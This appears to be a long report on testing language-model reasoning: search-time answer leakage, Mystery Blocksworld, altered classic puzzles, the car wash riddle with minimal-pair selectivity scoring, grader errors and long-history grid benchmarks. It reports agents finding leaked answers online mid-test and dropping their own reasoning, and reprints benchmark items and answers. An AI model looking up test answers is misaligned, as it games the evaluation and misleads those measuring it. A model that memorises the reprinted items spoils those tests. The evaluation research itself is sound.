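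A model with web access can look up the answer during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On one older question set, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. In one case it came across the answer on Chegg, a homework site, and dropped the reasoning it had begun. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set.

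Wang and colleagues estimate that these leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Finding a leaked answer doesn't raise an agent's score if it would have got the question right anyway, so the increase is smaller than the amount of leakage might suggest. Tongyi Deep Research scored 89% on the second set with web search switched off.

For riddles about objects, the evidence is anecdotal. A blog post, *The Car Wash Test*, reports that Gemini 3 Fast had found the riddle through web access, but the author seems to have inferred this from the model's reply. Testers can prevent such lookups by turning search off, but they can't as easily remove a riddle that a finished model saw in training.

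### Secret questions and new questions

SimpleBench relies on keeping its questions secret. Philip described them as "fully private, preventing contamination", which is too strong, because the team normally has to send the questions to a company's computers to test its commercial model. The company doesn't receive the answers, but it could keep the questions and have somebody solve them. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but outsiders can't rule it out. They also can't check the private questions for ambiguity or the answer key for mistakes.

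Another defence is to use questions written after a model's training data ends. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains 23,777 puzzles written by people, with answers verified by a community. Of the 255 puzzles in its pilot set, 56 date from after the cutoff. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 74.8% of the pilot set correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 66.1%.

Those totals include 163 puzzles from 2020 or earlier, which may well be in the models' training data. A score on the 56 newest would be better evidence, but with so few puzzles its standard error would be about six percentage points. Recent puzzles may also reuse old ideas, since puzzle writers often adapt earlier work. The set covers many kinds of puzzle besides scenes with objects, and GPT-6.1 Sol did best on those tagged as wordplay, riddles or rhymes.

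A generated question is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the model can still learn the template, as T5 did with the numbered boxes. A tester can respond by changing the wording as well as the details.

### Blocksworld in disguise

The best-known test of this kind uses Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a required stack. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University gave language models the rules, a starting position and a goal, and asked for a list of moves. They also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same rules but misleading names for the actions and facts.

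*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes the disguised rules. A solver can "attack" an object only if "province object", "planet object" and "harmony" are all true. In the ordinary version, the solver can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, it is on the table and the hand is empty. After an attack, "pain object" is true, which means the hand is holding the block. Here is a small problem in both wordings.

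| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A is on B | A craves B |
| | B and C are on the table | Planet B, planet C |
| | Nothing is on A or C | Province A, province C |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | B is on C | B craves C |
| Move 1 | Unstack A from B | Feast A from B |
| Move 2 | Put down A | Succumb A |
| Move 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| Move 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |

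In the ordinary version, the solver can easily see that A has to come off B first. In the disguised version, the solver has to notice that the starting conditions don't include "province B", which an attack on B requires, and then find an action that makes "province B" true. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it ignores what the names mean.

Early language models did not. According to *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 4.3% of 600 problems with misleading names and 2% with random ones. It had solved about 34% of the ordinary problems, and *PlanBench* concluded that this success was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones, as Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

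That paper also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguise had been public for some time, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one from random strings in case the model had trained on the old one. The score fell to 37.3%. o1-preview may have learned something about the published disguise, but the new version also changed the prompt format and replaced English words with meaningless strings, either of which could have made the problems harder.

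Some newer models have nearly closed the gap. In La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues' *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems without help from a planning program, though GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4's low score may have more to do with how it was run than with what it can do, since it averaged 28% across four planning tests, compared with 77% for GPT-5-mini, a smaller, older model. Another language model marked the plans by comparing each one with a reference, which is less reliable than executing the moves.

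Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A program checked every plan. The researchers then gave the models the same tasks with the names of all actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names, out of 360 |
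|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best of three conventional planners solved 234 tasks in each version, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead with ordinary names and only three tasks behind with random ones. Since the tasks were new, remembering particular answers can't explain these results.

Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from the structure of the rules. Recognising a domain might have helped, because Gemini could then apply a method it already knew, such as putting every block on the table before building the new stacks. But with the disguise, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks across the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and also seven fewer across the four it never recognised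 (from 141 to 134). If recognition had been the main reason for its success, the number should have fallen much more in the second group.

### What renaming takes away

A fall in score after renaming is harder to interpret than a score that holds up, because familiar names help people too. Someone who reads "stack B on C" can picture the result, but has to look up "overcome B from C" in the rules each time. A person might therefore solve fewer Mystery Blocksworld problems than ordinary ones in the same time without having memorised the ordinary ones.

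In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names for actions and facts in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless strings, in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B solved fewer of the problems as they replaced more of the names.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

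Debnath and colleagues generated the problems themselves, so Qwen is unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but it still solved 11 fewer when every name was replaced. They conclude that the new names were harder to interpret, since the rules and the shortest solutions hadn't changed. This is a good reason not to treat every such drop as evidence of memorised answers. However, the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen interpreted the rules less well without meaningful names, or had been relying on familiar phrases about blocks and making little use of the rules all along.

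GPT-4's results suggest that unfamiliar names were not its only difficulty. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a translation of the disguised terms, it could have turned each problem back into ordinary Blocksworld and solved about a third of them, but it solved only 10%. However, it may have made some mistakes because it had to translate and plan at the same time.

People cope well with milder rewording. *BRAINTEASER* (2023) grouped lateral-thinking puzzles with reworded versions and compared scores on single puzzles with scores on whole groups. People did only slightly worse on the groups, while every model did much worse. But the reworded versions were still in ordinary English, so the result doesn't show how well people would handle "province" and "pain".

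Renaming also suits some tests much better than others. The rules of Blocksworld are complete, so in principle a solver doesn't need familiar names. The riddle of the marble and the upturned cup relies on what readers know about cups. If the cup were called a "blicket", nobody could say where the marble was. For riddles like this, a tester has to keep the familiar objects and change what happens to them.

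### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

One way to tell reasoning from a remembered answer is to take a famous puzzle and remove whatever makes it hard. A model that works from the new text should solve it easily, but one that repeats the old solution will get it wrong.

Malek and colleagues did this with a puzzle about four people who have to cross a river. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80, Chris 60 and Dusty 40, and they have 20 kg of supplies. In the original, the boat carries 100 kg, so Chris and Dusty are the only two people who can cross together. They cross first, Dusty brings the boat back, Alex crosses alone, and Chris brings the boat back. Four more crossings in the same pattern get Brook over with the supplies. Chris and Dusty then cross together, which makes nine crossings.

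In the altered version, the boat can carry 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg, so they can all go together and the answer is one crossing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly added up the weights and noted that 290 kg was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and gave a five-crossing plan in which Chris and Dusty cross, Dusty returns, Alex and Brook cross, Chris returns, and Chris and Dusty cross again with the supplies.

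This plan makes no sense for a boat with room for everyone, and it doesn't solve the original puzzle either, because Alex and Brook together weigh 170 kg. But it matches the solution to another well-known puzzle, in which four people with one torch cross a bridge two at a time. The two fastest walkers cross first, one brings the torch back, the two slowest cross, the other fast walker brings the torch back, and the two fastest cross again. Claude's plan has the same steps, with the two lightest people in place of the two fastest. A model that was just bad at arithmetic would be unlikely to produce this sequence, so the steps in the answer are better evidence of recall than the fact that it was marked wrong.

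All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. In 22 of its 97 answers to the easy puzzles, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the easy puzzles into new settings to check that the models could handle the logic. In one puzzle, chameleons that change colour when they meet became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the new versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. This comparison is fairer than renaming because the new versions use ordinary words and keep helpful cues.

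The way Malek and colleagues chose the puzzles probably exaggerated the gap, though. The people who wrote the easy versions were told to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if they didn't. A model wrote the versions with new settings, and Malek and colleagues kept only those that the same model could solve. The copied solutions are harder to explain by this selection.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found larger drops with RoR-Bench, which contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the originals and 23% on the altered problems, while o1 fell from 86% to 30%.

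A model might have assumed that the user had made a typing mistake and answered the question they probably meant to ask. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problem was correct and should be taken literally. The statement raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%. Assuming a typing mistake may therefore explain part of o1's drop, but most of the drop remained.

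Some of the drop also has nothing to do with memory of a particular puzzle. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve, which raised the first score. Also, 32 of the altered problems, or 20% of the set, have no solution. A model that always tries to produce an answer would fail these even if it had never seen the originals, so they could account for at most 20 points of DeepSeek-R1's 64-point fall. Changing only the numbers would not have produced such a fall. Yan and colleagues told their writers not to do this because models already handle new numbers well. That suggests the models had learned a method and applied it where it no longer worked.

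In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%. Some variants are unclear. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The weather rules out the usual answer, that the river was frozen, and the multiple-choice version instead offers the answer that the dog is bald. A model could fail this question by repeating the frozen-river answer from memory or by rejecting a bald dog as equally implausible.

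Reasoning models were less likely to be misled by the variants. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still make some mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions, and remembered answers could explain some of them. Researchers could check this by comparing each wrong answer with the correct answer to the most familiar version of the question, since random slips would seldom match it.

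## Whether the answer depends on the fact that should decide it

A model that repeats the solution to an old puzzle has failed to use a fact that should have changed its answer. It can just as easily fail to use such a fact when its answer is right. A model that always recommended driving would pass the car wash riddle without using any information about where the car is. To find out whether an answer depends on a fact, a tester has to change the fact and see whether the answer changes.

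### The car wash test

The riddle became famous in February 2026, after a Mastodon user asked four leading chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking.

Within days, Opper, which gives developers access to many firms' models, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose to drive. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

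The models were right in 106 of the 530 repeats in the second round, or 20%, compared with 21% in the single run. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but this is only because the second round had a stricter standard. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about the same rate as the public in a poll that accompanied the test. The question was only days old, so it was almost certainly not in the models' training data.

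Some of the right answers were based on reasons that had nothing to do with the car. In the single run, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, argued that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them uses energy. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk.

Other right answers are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, was right all ten times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. The smaller model's answers may depend on the fact that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to answer "drive". Opper's test can't show which, because driving was always the right answer.

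### Two reasons to say "drive"

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these explanations by also asking about errands that don't need the car. Someone who only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash can walk there. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now answer "walk", but one that treats driving as the safe choice will probably still answer "drive".

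Two questions like these can form a minimal pair, meaning two versions of a question that differ in one small edit which reverses the correct answer. Driving is the constrained action here, because the presence constraint requires it. Let pA be the share of a model's answers that choose the constrained action when the constraint is active, and pR the share that choose it after somebody has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference between them:

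S = pA − pR

The balanced score is the model's average accuracy on the two versions. Its accuracy is pA on the first and 1 − pR on the second, so the average is (pA + 1 − pR)/2, which equals (1 + S)/2. A few imaginary models show how the measures work.

| What the model does | pA | pR | S | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
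| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drives only when the car is needed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A test with only the original question would give the first and last models the same perfect mark. Subtracting the balanced score from ordinary accuracy gives the size of this error:

pA − (1 + S)/2 = [pR − (1 − pA)]/2

Here pR is how often the model over-applies the constraint, and 1 − pA is how often it fails to apply the constraint when it should. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high by half the difference between the two. If a model makes both mistakes equally often, this overestimate is zero.

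In the study's main test, Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the constrained action when the constraint was active (pA = 1.00), but it also chose that action 18.4% of the time when nothing required it. Its selectivity was therefore 0.816 and its balanced score 0.908. A test with only the active versions would have given it 100%, which is 9.2 percentage points too high.

The balanced score treats the two mistakes as equally bad. That makes sense in a test of reasoning, but they aren't always equally bad for a user. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel. Defaulting to "drive" may be a good policy for a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot's answer depends on whether the car is needed there.

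### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues first studied how the car wash answer varies with distance, using seven openly available models. They didn't let the models write anything. Instead, they measured how likely each model was to answer "walk" or "drive" straight away, and calculated a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. At +2.2, the model finds "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive".

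They calculated the score for a car wash and for a coffee shop at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, so the coffee shop's score should start positive and become negative. The car wash's score should be negative at every distance.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | First distance that favours driving to the coffee shop | First distance that favours driving to the car wash |
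|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For each model, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need to bring the car shifted the curve towards driving without flattening it. It therefore affected the models' answers, but only as one factor alongside distance, when it should have settled the question. All the models correctly favoured driving once the car wash was far enough away, but because of the distance rather than the need to bring the car.

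At 100 metres, the distance in the original version of this test, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six, but the constraint didn't have an unusually large effect on it. On average, the constraint lowered its score by 2.5, compared with 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B and 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, which got every wording wrong. GPT-OSS-120B had a much weaker preference for walking without the constraint, so a similar shift was enough to change its answer.

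Its success was also fragile. In Opper's test, GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving only once in ten attempts. Opper worded the question differently and asked for reasons, and either change could explain the different result.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question to see which ones affected the answer. For example, they changed the goal to buying a coffee, or the distance to 100 kilometres. In an early version of the paper, they reported that distance was 8.7 to 38 times as influential as the goal. In the revised version, they use such ratios only as a rough ranking, because the ratios depend heavily on the replacement. Moving the car wash 100 kilometres away is a far bigger change than most, so it would be surprising if it had little effect.

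The curves for a petrol station and a tyre shop looked similar. The answer key for the tyre shop is doubtful, though, because its answer is to drive there on a flat tyre, which the paper elsewhere gives as an example of something that can't be done.

Other constraints sometimes did decide the answer. When a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models rejected it at every price. When the user had bought something too heavy to carry, four of six never recommended carrying it home, however short the distance. These models could follow at least some kinds of unstated requirement even when a low price or short distance favored the other answer.

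All these scores measure a model's immediate answer. Several of the models can reason at length before replying, but this method did not allow it.

### Five kinds of constraint

Li and colleagues built the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see whether the problem extends beyond the car wash. In the prompts that have a constraint, an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, points to an option that won't work. They tested each of 14 models ten times on every prompt. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the basic prompts with a constraint.

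| Constraint | Example of what a model has to notice | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence constraints, which require an object to be somewhere, were the hardest by 20 percentage points, so the car wash riddle belongs to an unusually difficult group. GPT-5.4 was right 60.6% of the time on these, compared with 99.4% when the obvious means couldn't do the job. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on presence constraints, with 91.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 29.4%.

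Stronger misleading details lowered accuracy more. On 19 scenarios tested with cues of three strengths, average accuracy was 70% with a strong cue, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

The models' mistakes clustered on particular prompts. The models were right in 84.2% of individual attempts at the basic prompts, and right in all ten attempts on 69.3% of those prompts. If each attempt had an independent 84.2% chance of success, they would have been right in all ten on only about 18% of the prompts.

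HOB also has versions with the constraint removed, and 12 of the 14 models were less reliable on these. But the two versions often differ in more than the constraint. In the car wash example, the person needs a clean car for a road trip tomorrow in the version with the constraint, and a gift card for a friend's birthday in the version without it. The two versions differ in length by about ten words on average. A language model also graded the answers after reading a description of the constraint, and people who checked a sample disagreed with its grades more often when there was no constraint. Li and colleagues therefore use HOB only to show how widespread the mistakes are.

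### One hundred minimal pairs

CORE-100 is a stricter version of the test, with the scenarios rebuilt as 100 minimal pairs. The two versions of a scenario have the same goal, options and format, and differ in length by at most two words. Two people checked that only the intended fact had changed. Five others answered each version, and a pair was accepted only if at least four of the five preferred the constrained action in one version and the alternative in the other.

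These rules removed 41 of the 141 candidate scenarios, 24 for specific faults and 17 because they failed the final round. One of the 41 was the car wash scenario from HOB, which still failed the checks after its one permitted rewrite.

Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, with seven attempts at each prompt. A simple program identified which option the model had chosen, so this part of the study didn't need another language model to judge the answers.

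| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
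| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well each one did. The models also ranked differently on selectivity than on the active versions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first on the active versions to fourth on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 beat Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on the active versions but scored below both on selectivity.

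Even so, most of these models behave very differently from the imaginary one that always drives. In 81 of the 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 usually switched options between the two versions. In the other 19, it usually chose the constrained action in both. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on the fact that should decide them, which counts against the view that such models only repeat a safe phrase.

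The models over-applied all five kinds of constraint at similar rates, from 19% to 28% of the time, but they missed one kind far more often than the others. When an object had to be present, they chose the constrained action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose it in 47% of its answers on presence and in all of its answers on the other four. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a presence constraint, so not all language models have this weakness.

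CORE-100 has two further versions of each scenario, one that states the constraint and one that adds an irrelevant clause of similar length. Stating the constraint helped the models that most often missed it. Compared with the irrelevant clause, it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. These two models could evidently use the constraint once it was stated, so their difficulty was mainly in thinking of it.

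The human figure is probably too high. It comes from the same ratings used to choose which scenarios to keep, so any scenario on which people disagreed much had already been removed. A fair comparison would need a new group of people to answer the final set. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.009 is too small to matter by itself, but a fairer human figure might put more of the models level with people or ahead of them. People also over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so language models aren't alone in leaning towards the cautious option.

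### Prompts that seem to help

A prompt can raise a model's score on the car wash riddle by getting it to take the car into account, or by making its answers more cautious in general. To distinguish these effects, Jo's reasoning template and the general warning that Wu and colleagues tried both need to be tested on questions where the cautious answer is wrong, which neither experiment included.

Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four of the models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal, or to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. They planned the resulting 12 comparisons before collecting the data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only one reliable improvement, a 0.041 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was asked to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates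 were negative.

For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions in the prompt raised pA by 0.004 and pR by 0.049. The prompt made the model less selective, but a tester who used only the active versions would have thought it harmless.

A fourth prompt did much more harm. It asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was missing and consider whether its answer would still work. This raised DeepSeek R1's rate of over-application by 31 percentage points and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on the active versions hardly changed.

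With the same instruction to list the conditions, Llama 4 Scout did worse on the HOB prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was supposed to help with. The share it answered correctly in all ten attempts fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. On the prompts without a constraint, that share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%, so the share for all 500 prompts still rose from 51.2% to 57.8%.

GPT-5.4 is a harder case. The instruction raised its HOB scores on both kinds of prompt by more than ten percentage points, as a real improvement would, but its selectivity fell on CORE-100. The two benchmarks differ in wording, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. CORE-100 deserves more weight because its pairs are better matched, but it tested only one version of each prompt, and a different instruction might still help.

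### Graders with the wrong answer key

Automated grading can cause the same confusion. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 in two ways. In one, they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and its grades matched the simple program's on all 480.

In the other, it also saw a description of the scenario's constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when the version it was grading had no constraint. It still agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the other versions, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to versions without the constraint. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers in that group as wrong, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that the models constantly applied constraints that weren't there.

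This is a reason to doubt some of the figures in a companion paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). That paper used an earlier set of 100 scenarios, also drawn from HOB, and had a language model grade every answer. It reported that prompts of the same four kinds cut accuracy on versions without a constraint by 28 to 65 percentage points. In the later study, the three main prompts changed that accuracy by less than five points in either direction.

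The two studies used different scenarios, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The grader is a more plausible cause, although the companion paper doesn't establish whether its grader made the same mistake. The companion paper's results on longer reasoning are also suspect, because they include an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its claim that extra reasoning makes models apply constraints almost everywhere therefore needs retesting with more reliable scoring.

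### What the pairs leave open

CORE-100 measures how a model's choices vary with the question, but different internal processes could produce the same choices. A model might represent the car as being at home, or it might have learned to associate phrases about washing a car with driving and phrases about gift cards with walking. Small edits to the questions make the second explanation less plausible across 100 scenarios, but they don't rule it out.

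Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for more direct evidence in the internal activity of two open models. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell prompts with a constraint from prompts without one. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then recorded each model's activity on a prompt that stated the constraint and copied it into the same model as it processed a prompt that didn't. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the correct answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

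They conclude that the models know the constraint but don't always use it. The probe is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two kinds of prompt contain different words, and a probe could tell them apart by wording even if the model had never worked out where the car needed to be.

The forced choice between two options also makes the test less like ordinary advice. A chatbot could tell a user to drive if they want the car washed and walk if they only want a gift card, or it could ask which they meant. CORE-100 gives no credit for either reply. But the format makes scoring much more reliable, and at least 99.3% of each model's answers followed it.

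The car wash riddle has become less useful as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that people could no longer reproduce the failure because the question was on Reddit and "It's been learned." That was too sweeping, because GPT-5.5 still recommended walking in two later polls by Opper, each with one vote from each of four models. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, and Claude, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all chose it in the other poll.

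Claude Opus 4.8 explained that walking would leave the car behind, which is the right reason but may be a remembered one. Paired scoring helps distinguish reasoning from memory, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would also give that answer about the gift card. But neither poll included a version in which walking was right, and no paired results seem to be available yet for the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result in July suggests that they could do well, but GPT-5.4's low selectivity suggests that general ability does not guarantee this.

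## Whether accuracy survives longer histories and changed viewpoints

The minimal pairs in CORE-100 change one fact in a very short scene. A model could pass them and still answer wrongly when a scene has forty events instead of one, or when the question is about what someone across the room can see.

A system that keeps a record of the scene can use it in all these cases. More events mean more updates, a different description of the same scene should produce the same record, and a new viewpoint only changes how the system reads it. A shortcut such as naming the last place mentioned works in a story with one move but usually fails in a story with ten, so shortcuts are a poor explanation for accuracy that holds up. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because people can picture three cups and still lose track of a shell game after enough swaps.

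### Grids that change up to 64 times

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on long histories. Each problem starts with a grid of 252 or 256 cells in two, three or four dimensions. The model receives this grid as a list of coordinates and values, along with the rules and a list of events, and has to return the whole final grid. A simulator calculates the correct answer.

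The events belong to eight families. One replaces every instance of a chosen value within a certain distance of a point, and another reflects the contents of a box. Two more replace each cell in a region with a sum based on its neighbours. Of the other four, one recolours a connected region, one grows or shrinks a region by one layer, one slides objects until something blocks them, and one pushes everything to one side and merges equal neighbours, as in the game 2048. Each history mixes events from one family with instructions that set a single cell.

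The table gives the number of completely correct grids out of 192.

| Model | No events | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 192 | 183 | 145 | 87 | 57 | 25 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 192 | 137 | 91 | 61 | 35 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 192 | 148 | 33 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 188 | 150 | 31 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 191 | 96 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 191 | 69 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

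With no events, the models only had to copy the starting grid, which they almost always did correctly. The answer format was therefore not the main difficulty. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 did better than Claude 5 Sonnet after one event but much worse after eight, so a test with only short histories would have given the wrong ranking for longer ones.

### How one slip spreads

An early mistake can spoil the final grid, as in this made-up example with a single row of eight cells. Here 0 means an empty cell, and a region is a run of neighbouring cells with the same value. The solver misses the first of three events but carries out the other two correctly.

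| Event | Correct row | Solver's row | Wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 0 1 1 1 2 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 2 0 | 0 |
| Set the third cell to 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 2 0 | 1 |
| Change the first cell's region to 2 | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 0 | 2 2 0 1 1 1 2 0 | 4 |
| Change the seventh cell's region to 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 0 | 2 2 0 1 1 1 3 0 | 6 |

The missed event should have joined two regions. Because they stayed separate, the next change reached two cells instead of six, and the last reached one instead of seven.

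Some slips cause far fewer errors. If the solver had instead missed an instruction to put a 4 in the last cell, which no later event would have touched, the final row would have had one wrong cell. Exact-match accuracy gives both answers zero, but counting wrong cells shows which is closer to correct.

The two measures can therefore rank models differently. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 had 33 perfect grids and MiniMax M2.5 had 31. On the 84 problems where both returned a readable but wrong grid, Kimi's median answer had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax's had 67. After one event, MiniMax had slightly more perfect grids, but the worst tenth of its wrong grids had about 55 or more wrong cells, compared with about 10 or more for Kimi.

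The rankings can also differ because the measures cover different answers. After 64 events, Claude 5 Sonnet got 90.5% of cells right on average and GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.6%, although GPT-5.6 Sol had more perfect grids. The cell averages include only answers that the scoring program could read as a grid. Claude 5 Sonnet gave an empty or invalid answer to 134 of the 192 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol to one. Claude 5 Sonnet's average therefore probably leaves out most of the problems it found hardest.

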